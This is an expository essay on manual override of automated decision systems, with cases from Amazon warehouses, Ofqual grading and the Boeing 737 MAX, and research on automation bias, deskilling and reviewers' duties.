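# Manual override as a professional duty in organizations that rely on automated decision systems

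## What a manual override is

A manual override occurs when a person replaces, blocks or reverses the output of an automated decision system in a particular case. The system is software, with or without AI, that makes a decision or produces a score or recommendation used to make one. Employers use such software to sort applicants and flag slow workers, welfare agencies use it to check claims, and hospitals use it to read scans. These organizations usually say that a person can overrule the result. The reliability of that assurance varies widely, as a dispute over Amazon's warehouses shows.

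### Two statements about one warehouse system

In 2018 Amazon was defending itself before the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that hears complaints of retaliation against workers, after a warehouse worker blamed their dismissal on a complaint they had made to human resources about a manager. Amazon's outside lawyer replied in a letter that the worker's productivity was the only reason. Lecher (2019) reported on the letter for The Verge in April 2019, in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system*. According to an extract of that report in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018 at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 employees.

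The lawyer wrote that the system tracks each worker's rate and generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Further on in the same letter, the lawyer added that managers could override a notice if the system had applied a policy incorrectly, which later seemed to contradict the first statement. The legal commentary site JD Supra quotes the passage about overrides in abridged form.

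Software can write a notice with no human help, and a manager can still cancel it before it reaches the worker. This requires a delay between writing and delivery, grounds that the policy accepts, and a way to record the exemption. According to the letter, managers had 14 days to deliver a notice before it expired. Acceptable grounds for an exemption included late delivery, lack of work and mechanical trouble. Managers had no control over the rates themselves, so they could cancel a warning because a conveyor had broken down but not because the target was too high.

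Amazon required its managers to deliver the software's dismissal notices on time, so a manager who handed one over wasn't deciding anything, and the handover shouldn't count as human control. This is true even though an undelivered notice expired by itself, which meant that every dismissal formally depended on a human act.

In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon then went further than its lawyer had, calling it "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system". It said the lawyer's statements were wrong and that it was working to correct the record with the labor board. The denial is consistent with the letter only if generating a termination notice does not count as terminating someone.

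Later evidence shows that people are involved in the process, though the decision doesn't always rest with the worker's own manager. Amazon's internal guidance (2023) on "time off task", the minutes a worker spends away from assigned work, has human resources or operations staff judge whether the lost time warrants feedback. The area manager, who runs that part of the floor, then logs the incident using wording those staff help to supply. Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager at Amazon's Phoenix warehouses from 2020 to early 2022, recalled in an interview excerpted by Fortune (2022) that managers joked that writing anyone up was futile because human resources would exempt it. People were overruling disciplinary outcomes, but from an office and at a time when Amazon badly needed staff.

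This evidence is not enough to establish what happened in Baltimore, because the guidance came later and concerns idle time, and Garrigan worked elsewhere in unusual conditions. The most useful figure would be the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. About 300 dismissals went through, but without the number of notices that managers cancelled, an outsider cannot tell whether anyone used the power to override or whether it existed only in the letter.

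### The decision loop

An automated decision passes through six stages. A person can act at most of them, and the result depends on the stage. The warehouse system illustrates these stages. Some of the detail below comes from *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers*, PressProgress' account of internal documents from Amazon's Canadian operation.

1. Data. A scanner records each item a worker handles and each gap between scans. A person can correct the record here, for instance by entering that a machine was down.
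2. Score. Software turns the scans into a rate and compares it with a target. In the Canadian documents, Amazon sets the target at the level that 75% of workers reach or exceed. Whoever chose that percentage acted at this stage; the line manager has no say in it.
3. Recommendation. The software flags the workers who fall short (those in the bottom 5% become eligible for corrective action) and produces a notice. By the lawyer's account, no supervisor takes part.
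4. Decision. The notice becomes the company's position, either because someone approves it or because nobody objects in time. A manager can replace or block the output here.
5. Effect. The worker receives the warning or loses the job. A person can still reverse the outcome, but the worker may already have lost pay.
6. Feedback. The outcome becomes data for the next round. People can look at the accumulated results and ask whether the system has a fault.

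Early overrides matter more than they seem to because of the feedback stage. In the Canadian documents, the third written warning is the last before the process can move to termination, so a manager who lets a doubtful first warning stand has moved the worker one step closer to dismissal. Cancelling a single notice does not stop the target itself from rising, however. If the slowest workers leave and faster ones replace them, the level that 75% of the workforce reaches goes up, and some people who were safe before now fall below it.

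### Acts that resemble an override

People also call several other acts overrides, both in company policies and in ordinary speech. These acts differ in who starts them and what they change.

| Act | Who begins it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The reviewer, meaning the person assigned to examine outputs and entitled to change them | One output |
| Review | The reviewer | Possibly nothing: the reviewer examines an output and may leave it as it is |
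| Appeal | The person whom the decision affects | One output, if someone with the power to override agrees |
| Escalation | A reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to decide | Who decides |
| Stop | Someone with control over the system | Every output of the system, or of one of its tasks, until someone restarts it |
| Rule change | Those who own or maintain the system | Future outputs; earlier ones stand unless someone reopens them |

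Appeal is the most common substitute that companies offer for override. Amazon's termination process included an appeal system, according to the extract on Slashdot. An appeal is worth having, but the worker has to spot the error and argue the case, often after the decision has taken effect. A reviewer who overrides a faulty notice spares the worker all of that.

A newer dispute at Amazon involved several of these acts. Business Insider reported in July 2026 on software that Amazon is testing to assign warehouse workers to posts. Two summaries of its report, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* and IT之家's more detailed *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), describe managers who kept overriding the software's recommendations. One manager instead escalated the problem, asking for the automatic control to be turned off at once and promising to explain later. This led to a stop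 when a product manager suspended enforcement within minutes. Amazon's planning documents proposed a rule change to restrict overrides by limiting how far managers could depart from the algorithm.

Amazon rejects the story's premise. It says that it is testing the software at a small number of US sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the messages came from a few people in a channel meant for criticism. Even on Amazon's account, the managers' final say is a setting that the company can change.

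### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers say a person is "in the loop" when that person must approve an output before it takes effect, so an unexamined case waits. A person "on the loop" watches the system work and may step in, but an unexamined case goes ahead.

Amazon's procedures include both. In KUOW's account of the 2018 letter, managers could stop the system from sending a warning if a worker's explanation satisfied them, which puts the managers on the loop. Under the later guidance on time off task, staff must first judge that feedback is warranted, which puts them in the loop. The later arrangement is not always safer, because a person who must approve four hundred items before lunch can click through all of them, while someone who watches a slower process and knows it well may catch an important error.

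A recommendation that people nearly always follow works like an automated decision. If an agency's software recommends an outcome in 1,000 cases and the official changes two, the other 998 people get exactly what the software alone would have given them, errors included. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, puts the condition more carefully. The process becomes equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The paper calls this "quasi-automation", a borrowed term.

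The reason an official accepts the software's output matters because a low override rate proves little by itself. An official who checks every case may still rarely override software that is right 998 times in 1,000. Distinguishing that official from one who accepts outputs without checking requires knowing what each does when the output is wrong, which takes a later audit or a test with planted errors.

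The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced a tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but the paper describes them as frequently following the tool. It does not report how often they did so or how often they were wrong to, so the example shows how the problem can arise but gives little evidence of its size. The paper does not class all recommendation software as automated decision-making. However, where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it advises the deployer (the organization using the system, not the company that built it) to treat the system as if it acted alone and to design the oversight accordingly.

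### Three layers of oversight

Overriding single outputs is one part of human oversight, the assigned work of monitoring a system and intervening where needed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a second loop around the system's own. In this second loop, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then check the effects of their intervention. They argue that at least three layers of people need to run this loop, and illustrate the layers with a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

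Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many outputs. For example, a designer may notice that the model is losing accuracy over many scans and retrain it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might read patient reports and require the retraining.

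In most organizations, line managers, caseworkers and clinicians belong to the real-time layer. Engineers and data analysts do most of the systemic work, and lawyers and compliance officers staff the compliance layer. Senior managers seldom see individual outputs, but they decide whether the system stays in use, who may override it and how much time reviewers get, so they belong to the systemic layer. They also answer for what the compliance staff find. In the hospital example, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has failed.

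These are roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the designers that the same mistake keeps coming up. That message is important because correcting individual cases leaves the next person exposed to the same error. Amazon's area managers could exempt a notice, but only someone in another layer could change the rate target that produced it.

Adding overseers does not automatically increase oversight. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that the division of responsibility between them would become unclear.

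### Formal authority, real authority and automation bias

Formal authority is the right to override that a policy, contract or law grants. The 2018 letter described managers' formal authority to cancel a notice when the system had misapplied a policy. Real authority is the power a person has in practice to override, which depends on the time, information and tools available to them and on the consequences of overriding.

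The EDPS points out that an operator may have every right to reject a recommendation and still accept it for fear of the consequences if the machine later turns out to have been right. Operators may also lack the information they need to override a decision. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, told BloombergQuint that the company had noticed some warehouse bosses becoming little more than "faces behind laptops". A manager who rarely talks to the workers will seldom learn of a problem, such as a broken scanner, that would justify cancelling a warning.

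Reviewers sometimes lack formal authority too. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could review the process and point out problems, but it could not override the algorithm because, as the EDPS notes, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

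Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for evidence against it or giving that evidence weight. Experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. It differs from a lack of authority because the person is free to intervene but sees no reason to. Training may therefore help a manager who trusts the system too much, but it will do little for one who knows the system is wrong and expects a reprimand for saying so.

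Suppose an area manager has to deliver a termination notice and suspects that a faulty scanner produced the low rate behind it. Does the manager have enough time and information to check the suspicion, and a working way to cancel the notice? If so, is the manager required to intervene, or only permitted to? And will the organization let the manager cancel the notice, or will it count the cancellation against the manager?

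## What a person needs in order to override

The area manager who suspects a faulty scanner needs more than the right to cancel the termination notice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what else such a person needs, in a definition that other researchers have since built on.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person overseeing a system does this effectively, they argue, if and only if four conditions hold:

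- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role is for.

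The power an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the fault to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", controls that seem to work but change nothing, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organization ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. By this test, a manager who expects a reprimand for cancelling a notice has the power to cancel it, but the expected reprimand weakens the manager's intention to use that power. Causal power is therefore narrower than real authority, which also depends on the consequences of overriding.

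Self-control depends on the job as well as on character. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however conscientious the person is. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking at a phone. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect as boredom.

Overseers who have power, knowledge and self-control also need the right intentions. A racist admissions officer who meets the other conditions could use overrides to push down applicants of color. A more common problem is a job with conflicting aims. An HR manager who must invite only the strongest candidates has a reason to leave an unfair ranking alone if correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

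Motivation also depends on what the work is like. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they worked out where the AI tended to go wrong, or concentrated on borderline cases.

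According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, an organization that withholds the information a reviewer needs cannot fairly blame that reviewer for missing an error. Sterz and colleagues warn, however, against treating the definition as a legal test.

A practical weakness of the definition is that an auditor cannot tell from words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" how much knowledge or motivation a given reviewer must have. Sterz and colleagues left this open on purpose because the answer differs between a factory and a courtroom. The conditions also overlap. Time pressure reduces both what a person can find out and what they can do, and automation bias can damage knowledge, attention and motivation together. The list is most useful for working out why an override didn't happen.

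### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a month. The reviewer notices 60% of them, knows the right correction for 80% of those, and acts on 50% of the errors they know how to correct.

100 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 24

Of 100 errors, the reviewer corrects 24. The reviewer misses 40, notices 12 without knowing the right answer, and knows the right answer for the other 24 but does nothing. The success rates at these three steps are 60%, 80% and 50%. None looks disastrous by itself, but together they leave most of the errors uncorrected.

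The first two percentages measure whether the reviewer notices errors and knows how to correct them, while the third combines the effects of power, self-control and intentions. This distinction matters for deciding what to fix. If training raised the share of errors noticed from 60% to 90%, the reviewer would correct 36. If the reviewer instead acted on every error they already knew how to correct, the total would be 48. The figure of 36 is probably too high, since the errors that people notice only after training are likely to be subtler and harder to correct.

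An override log would record only the 24 corrections, not the step at which each of the other 76 errors got through. The example also leaves out the correct outputs that the same reviewer might wrongly change.

### Capability and feasibility

Gaube and colleagues start from the four conditions and divide the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A warehouse manager may never see the scanner's fault log, may overlook the relevant line, or may mistake that line for a sign of a slow worker.

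Overriding a system requires both a capable overseer and a feasible intervention. Capability covers the person's permissions, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility covers whether any intervention available at that moment would address the risk, how much time and effort it would take, what it would cost, and what harm a wrong intervention could do. A radiologist may have the skill and permission to correct an AI-written report but work in a clinic that allows three minutes per scan when a correction takes ten. More training would not help, so the clinic would have to change the schedule or make corrections quicker.

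#### Ofqual: knowledge without power

In England's 2020 exam grading, teachers had what they needed to override an algorithm except the power to do so. After the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, schools submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm kept the ranking but made little use of the predicted grades. It assigned grades to fit a spread based mainly on the school's results in earlier years. A teacher could rank an exceptional student first but could not raise the top grade that the spread allowed, even if that grade was low because the school's past results were weak.

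Teachers knew the students but, like Ofqual's external advisers, could not change a grade the algorithm produced. Better explanations of the algorithm would not have given them that power.

The government and Ofqual had always had the power to stop using the algorithm's A-level grades, but they did not know the individual students. After protests in August 2020, they abandoned those grades four days after the results came out and let students have their teachers' predictions where these were higher.

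#### The Boeing 737 MAX: power without knowledge

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610. The pilots had working controls to override each push, using switches on the control column, or to stop them altogether by cutting power to the motor that MCAS used. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, but the crew never cut the power, and all 189 people on board died.

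A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the trim motor and landed safely. They had not read about MCAS either. They needed only to recognize that the aircraft was trimming itself wrongly and to know which switches would stop it. This is consistent with the second condition, which requires only sufficient knowledge.

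Boeing then told pilots about the cut-off procedure. In March 2019 the same software activated on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and this crew did cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The second crew was more capable of intervening than the first, but the intervention had become nearly infeasible. The US National Transportation Safety Board maintained that the crew could have saved the aircraft by handling it correctly, including managing the engine thrust. If so, the intervention was feasible at first, but only for minutes.

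Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault in about four seconds. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to put people in situations like this. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators had moved from running a process by hand to watching a computer run it.

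Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including every situation they failed to foresee. An operator who takes over is therefore likely to face an unusual problem, and needs more skill than the old manual job required. Automation also removes the daily practice that kept operators skilled. People lose the feel for a process they no longer control, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

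Watching the system is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even a motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also need grounds for rejecting a decision, and it is unclear what those would be if the company installed the computer because it decides better than they do.

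Bainbridge added that the first generation of overseers hides the problem because they learned the job by hand, which their successors will not have done. Suppose a welfare agency's software clears the simple claims and sends caseworkers the doubtful ones. An experienced caseworker can compare a strange claim with the thousands of ordinary ones they have handled, but a new recruit may have handled hardly any.

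After automation, a plant can have far fewer emergencies even though its operators handle each one worse. The argument is weaker where people have time. A pilot must remember within seconds what to do, but a caseworker can look up a rule or ask a colleague. Bainbridge's remedies were regular periods of manual control or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice from real events.

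### Experts who receive wrong answers

Experiments on automation bias remove many of these obstacles. Participants have relevant training and are completely free to reject the software's answer, so when they fail to override it, the cause is mostly what they notice and believe.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

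| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the images that came with wrong suggestions. These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and erred far more often than systems in use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, so some of the radiologists might have misread those twelve images anyway.

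In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience may therefore fully protect readers from being misled by the AI in some tasks, though nine readers are too few to be sure.

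Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Such errors are especially hard to override because the screen shows no claim for the reader to question.

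#### Explanations and training

Many designers hope that explanations will let people catch bad recommendations. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Each recommendation came with no explanation, an empty one, four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, or relevant prescribing rules. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

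Without recommendations, the clinicians averaged 0.357. With correct recommendations they averaged 0.384, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and with wrong ones they averaged 0.299. The lowest average, 0.262, came from wrong recommendations shown with the four features. One plausible reason is that a short list of true facts about the patient makes a bad choice look considered without giving the clinician a way to test it. The experiment is good evidence that explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but it is weaker evidence that one type did extra harm, because the ranges of uncertainty for the different explanations overlap widely.

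The clinicians' confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent, so it gave them no sign that a recommendation was wrong. Scepticism was not enough either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed its recommendations 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy and higher confidence. These results come from written cases in which Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the product of a different model, whereas people in a real clinic could learn over time how far to trust a particular tool.

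Training people about AI does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, as Sánchez notes. Half could consult error-free advice from a language model. The other half received advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

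People may simply be bad at rejecting advice that they cannot easily check. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### Forming a view before seeing the answer

A popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own judgment before they see the software's answer, so that they form their view independently and can still use the answer to correct it. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing.

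*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of the remedy. It describes the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system they had been told was 96% accurate. The system's reliability fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue to the malfunction. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

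Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw it at the start. When there are two possible answers and the AI is always wrong, every correct answer is an override, so the people who judged first went along with a wrong answer almost half the time.

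The participants' initial, unaided accuracy at hearing heart murmurs showed no significant decline over the four blocks. It was also higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's answer, so some of them must have given up a right answer. Their confidence in their own first judgments began to fall sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system concluded that the fault was their own. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

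Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, however, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. The two results are compatible if the order generally affects how much people rely on the AI, but a first opinion offers little protection to someone who distrusts it. The heart-sound trial was also an extreme case, because almost half the participants had no professional experience, the decline was fast, and nobody could examine the patient. It shows that an organization cannot assume reviewers will catch a failing system just because they judge first, though judging first may still help in other settings.

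Information that no individual participant had, such as a running count of how often the AI had been right, might have helped. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track a system across many patients, are better placed to detect a malfunction than a physician under time pressure.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's claim about lost practice is harder to test, because researchers must follow people at work for months. The best-known recent attempt is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 specialists, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. After the introduction, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others, which let the researchers compare unaided colonoscopies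 from the three months before with those from the three months after.

The specialists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and an association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

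In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, offered other explanations. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the specialists may have been tired or hurried. The clinics may also have changed their routines when they introduced the AI. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits might explain the result.

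The study's numbers support that last doubt. The specialists still performed 648 unaided procedures in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. They were still practicing, so disuse, Bainbridge's mechanism, is an unlikely cause. If the AI was responsible, a more plausible explanation is that people who get used to prompts search less carefully on days without them.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The rate for the six experienced endoscopists was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5%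 with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. The rate after removal did not differ significantly from the starting rate in either group.

The Norwegian researchers tested people after the AI was gone, while the Polish researchers tested people who were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Their measure also ignores the smallest polyps, so it could not reveal a loss confined to those. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did few procedures in the final phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses work by Okumura and colleagues, who found that unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use. However, ordinary learning over those years could hide a loss.

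The evidence for permanent deskilling is therefore weak. But a temporary effect would matter nearly as much for overrides, because reviewers have to catch the software's errors while using it. Such an effect would also weaken the case for Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual practice, because the Polish specialists got that practice every day the AI was off and their detection rate still fell.

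## When the power to override becomes a duty

The obligation to override a system comes from the reviewer's role and the facts of the case. Having the controls, knowledge and skill to do so does not by itself create that obligation.

### Permission, power and duty

A manager has permission to cancel a dismissal notice if no rule forbids it. They have the power to cancel it if the cancellation will take effect, and a duty to cancel it if letting it stand would be wrong.

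A manager may have permission to override a decision but be unable to do so because the cancel button is broken. A trainee who has borrowed a colleague's password can override it without permission. Even a manager with both the permission and the power does not always have a duty to override. One who may waive a first warning as a kindness, for example, does nothing wrong by letting it stand. The 2018 letter from Amazon's lawyer leaves open whether a manager would have failed in the job by delivering a notice despite knowing that the system had misapplied a policy.

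### Three duties

A duty to override faulty outputs would achieve little alone, because a reviewer who never looked at the outputs would not know when it applied. Effective oversight involves three duties:

- Keep the ability to intervene: have working controls, enough time and information, and the skill to use them.
- Pay attention: examine outputs closely enough to notice when one may be wrong.
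- Override in a given case: change or block an output when there is sufficient reason to.

A person can breach any one of these duties while meeting the other two. Imagine three warehouse managers who each receive 50 dismissal notices in a week. The day manager has let their access to the cancellation tool lapse, but reads all 50 notices carefully and finds them correct, so the only breach is the lapsed access. The evening manager has working access but approves all 50 unread. These also happen to be correct, so the only breach is inattention. The night manager has access, reads everything, sees that a broken scanner produced one of the notices, and delivers it anyway. An audit limited to wrongful dismissals would find only the night manager's breach, because the other two managers happened to receive no incorrect notices.

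Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, acted much like the evening manager. *The looming AI risk* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, recounts a 2023 ProPublica investigation. An algorithm picked out claims in which the procedure was not on an approved list for the diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied more than 60,000 claims in a month. Even if many of those denials were correct, the doctors could not have known it. They also could not have met the duty of attention at that volume, because spending two minutes on each claim would take 2,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750. Whoever designed the process had failed to preserve the ability to intervene.

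### An argument for the duty

The argument that reviewers have such duties runs as follows:

1. Whoever holds a role answers for the decisions made in it.
2. A machine cannot answer for them.
3. Nobody can properly answer for what they could not change.
4. So the role-holder must keep the power to change decisions and use it when there is sufficient reason.

The premise about machines rules out giving a role to software and declaring the software responsible for it. The premises still don't fully support the conclusion, because they explain why the role-holder should have power over decisions but not why they should use it. The argument also needs the claim that certain roles exist partly to protect the people they affect.

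Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during operations, because of the positions they occupy, whether or not they have promised anything. By the same reasoning, a manager who issues dismissals must guard against wrongful ones. A manager who can see that a dismissal notice is wrong, and can cancel it, fails in the role by letting it through.

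#### The employer's instructions

Employees generally must follow their employer's lawful and reasonable instructions. If an employer tells a manager to deliver every notice the system produces, the manager seems responsible for delivering them but not for the decisions behind them.

An executive who instructs a manager not to override the system has decided in advance what will happen in every case, including the faulty ones, and is responsible for those decisions. The manager must still notice and report errors, and the duty to obey does not extend to unlawful acts.

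IMD's contributors go further, arguing that middle managers must take responsibility for every system recommendation they act on and cannot excuse themselves by blaming the algorithm. This is persuasive for the Cigna doctors, whom the company employed specifically to exercise clinical judgment, but less so for a supervisor whose job gives them no say in the outcome. The premise about roles is sound, but an organization has to look at what a role involves before deciding whose decision it is.

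#### The IBM line

Answering for a decision means explaining it when asked and accepting any blame or penalty that follows. Software can generate an explanation, but an employer cannot discipline the software or make it compensate a worker.

The best-known statement of this premise is a page from 1979 that people usually attribute to IBM. According to the page, a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what is known about the page's origin. Someone found it among their father's work documents. A Twitter user shared an image of it, probably for the first time in February 2017, and said it came from internal IBM training. The user later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist could not find the page in several searches of the company's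 collection, although branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

The evidence for the date and origin is therefore an image and the word of the person who posted it. The story is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it from IBM's records. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, published on IBM's website in January 2025, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". It gives no further reference and appeared eight years after the image, so it does not count as independent confirmation. Bonderud also departs from the line's conclusion, predicting that AI will almost certainly make some management decisions.

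People can answer for decisions they hand over to something else. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result. Because computers can't answer for decisions, a person must do so, but it doesn't follow that a computer must never produce one.

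#### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, agreed that people cannot justly be held responsible for what they could not control, but concluded that this can leave nobody responsible for what a learning machine does. An ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, so the operator is responsible for using it and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. A machine that continues to learn after delivery may behave in ways that neither could predict.

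One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and nobody was operating the elevator. In such cases no one has enough control to be held responsible for the harm, and Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close it and that giving up such machines was unrealistic.

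Matthias considered having a human expert check each output, but dismissed this as a "trivial solution". A rural clinic might use a machine to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist, and it would not need the machine if it had one.

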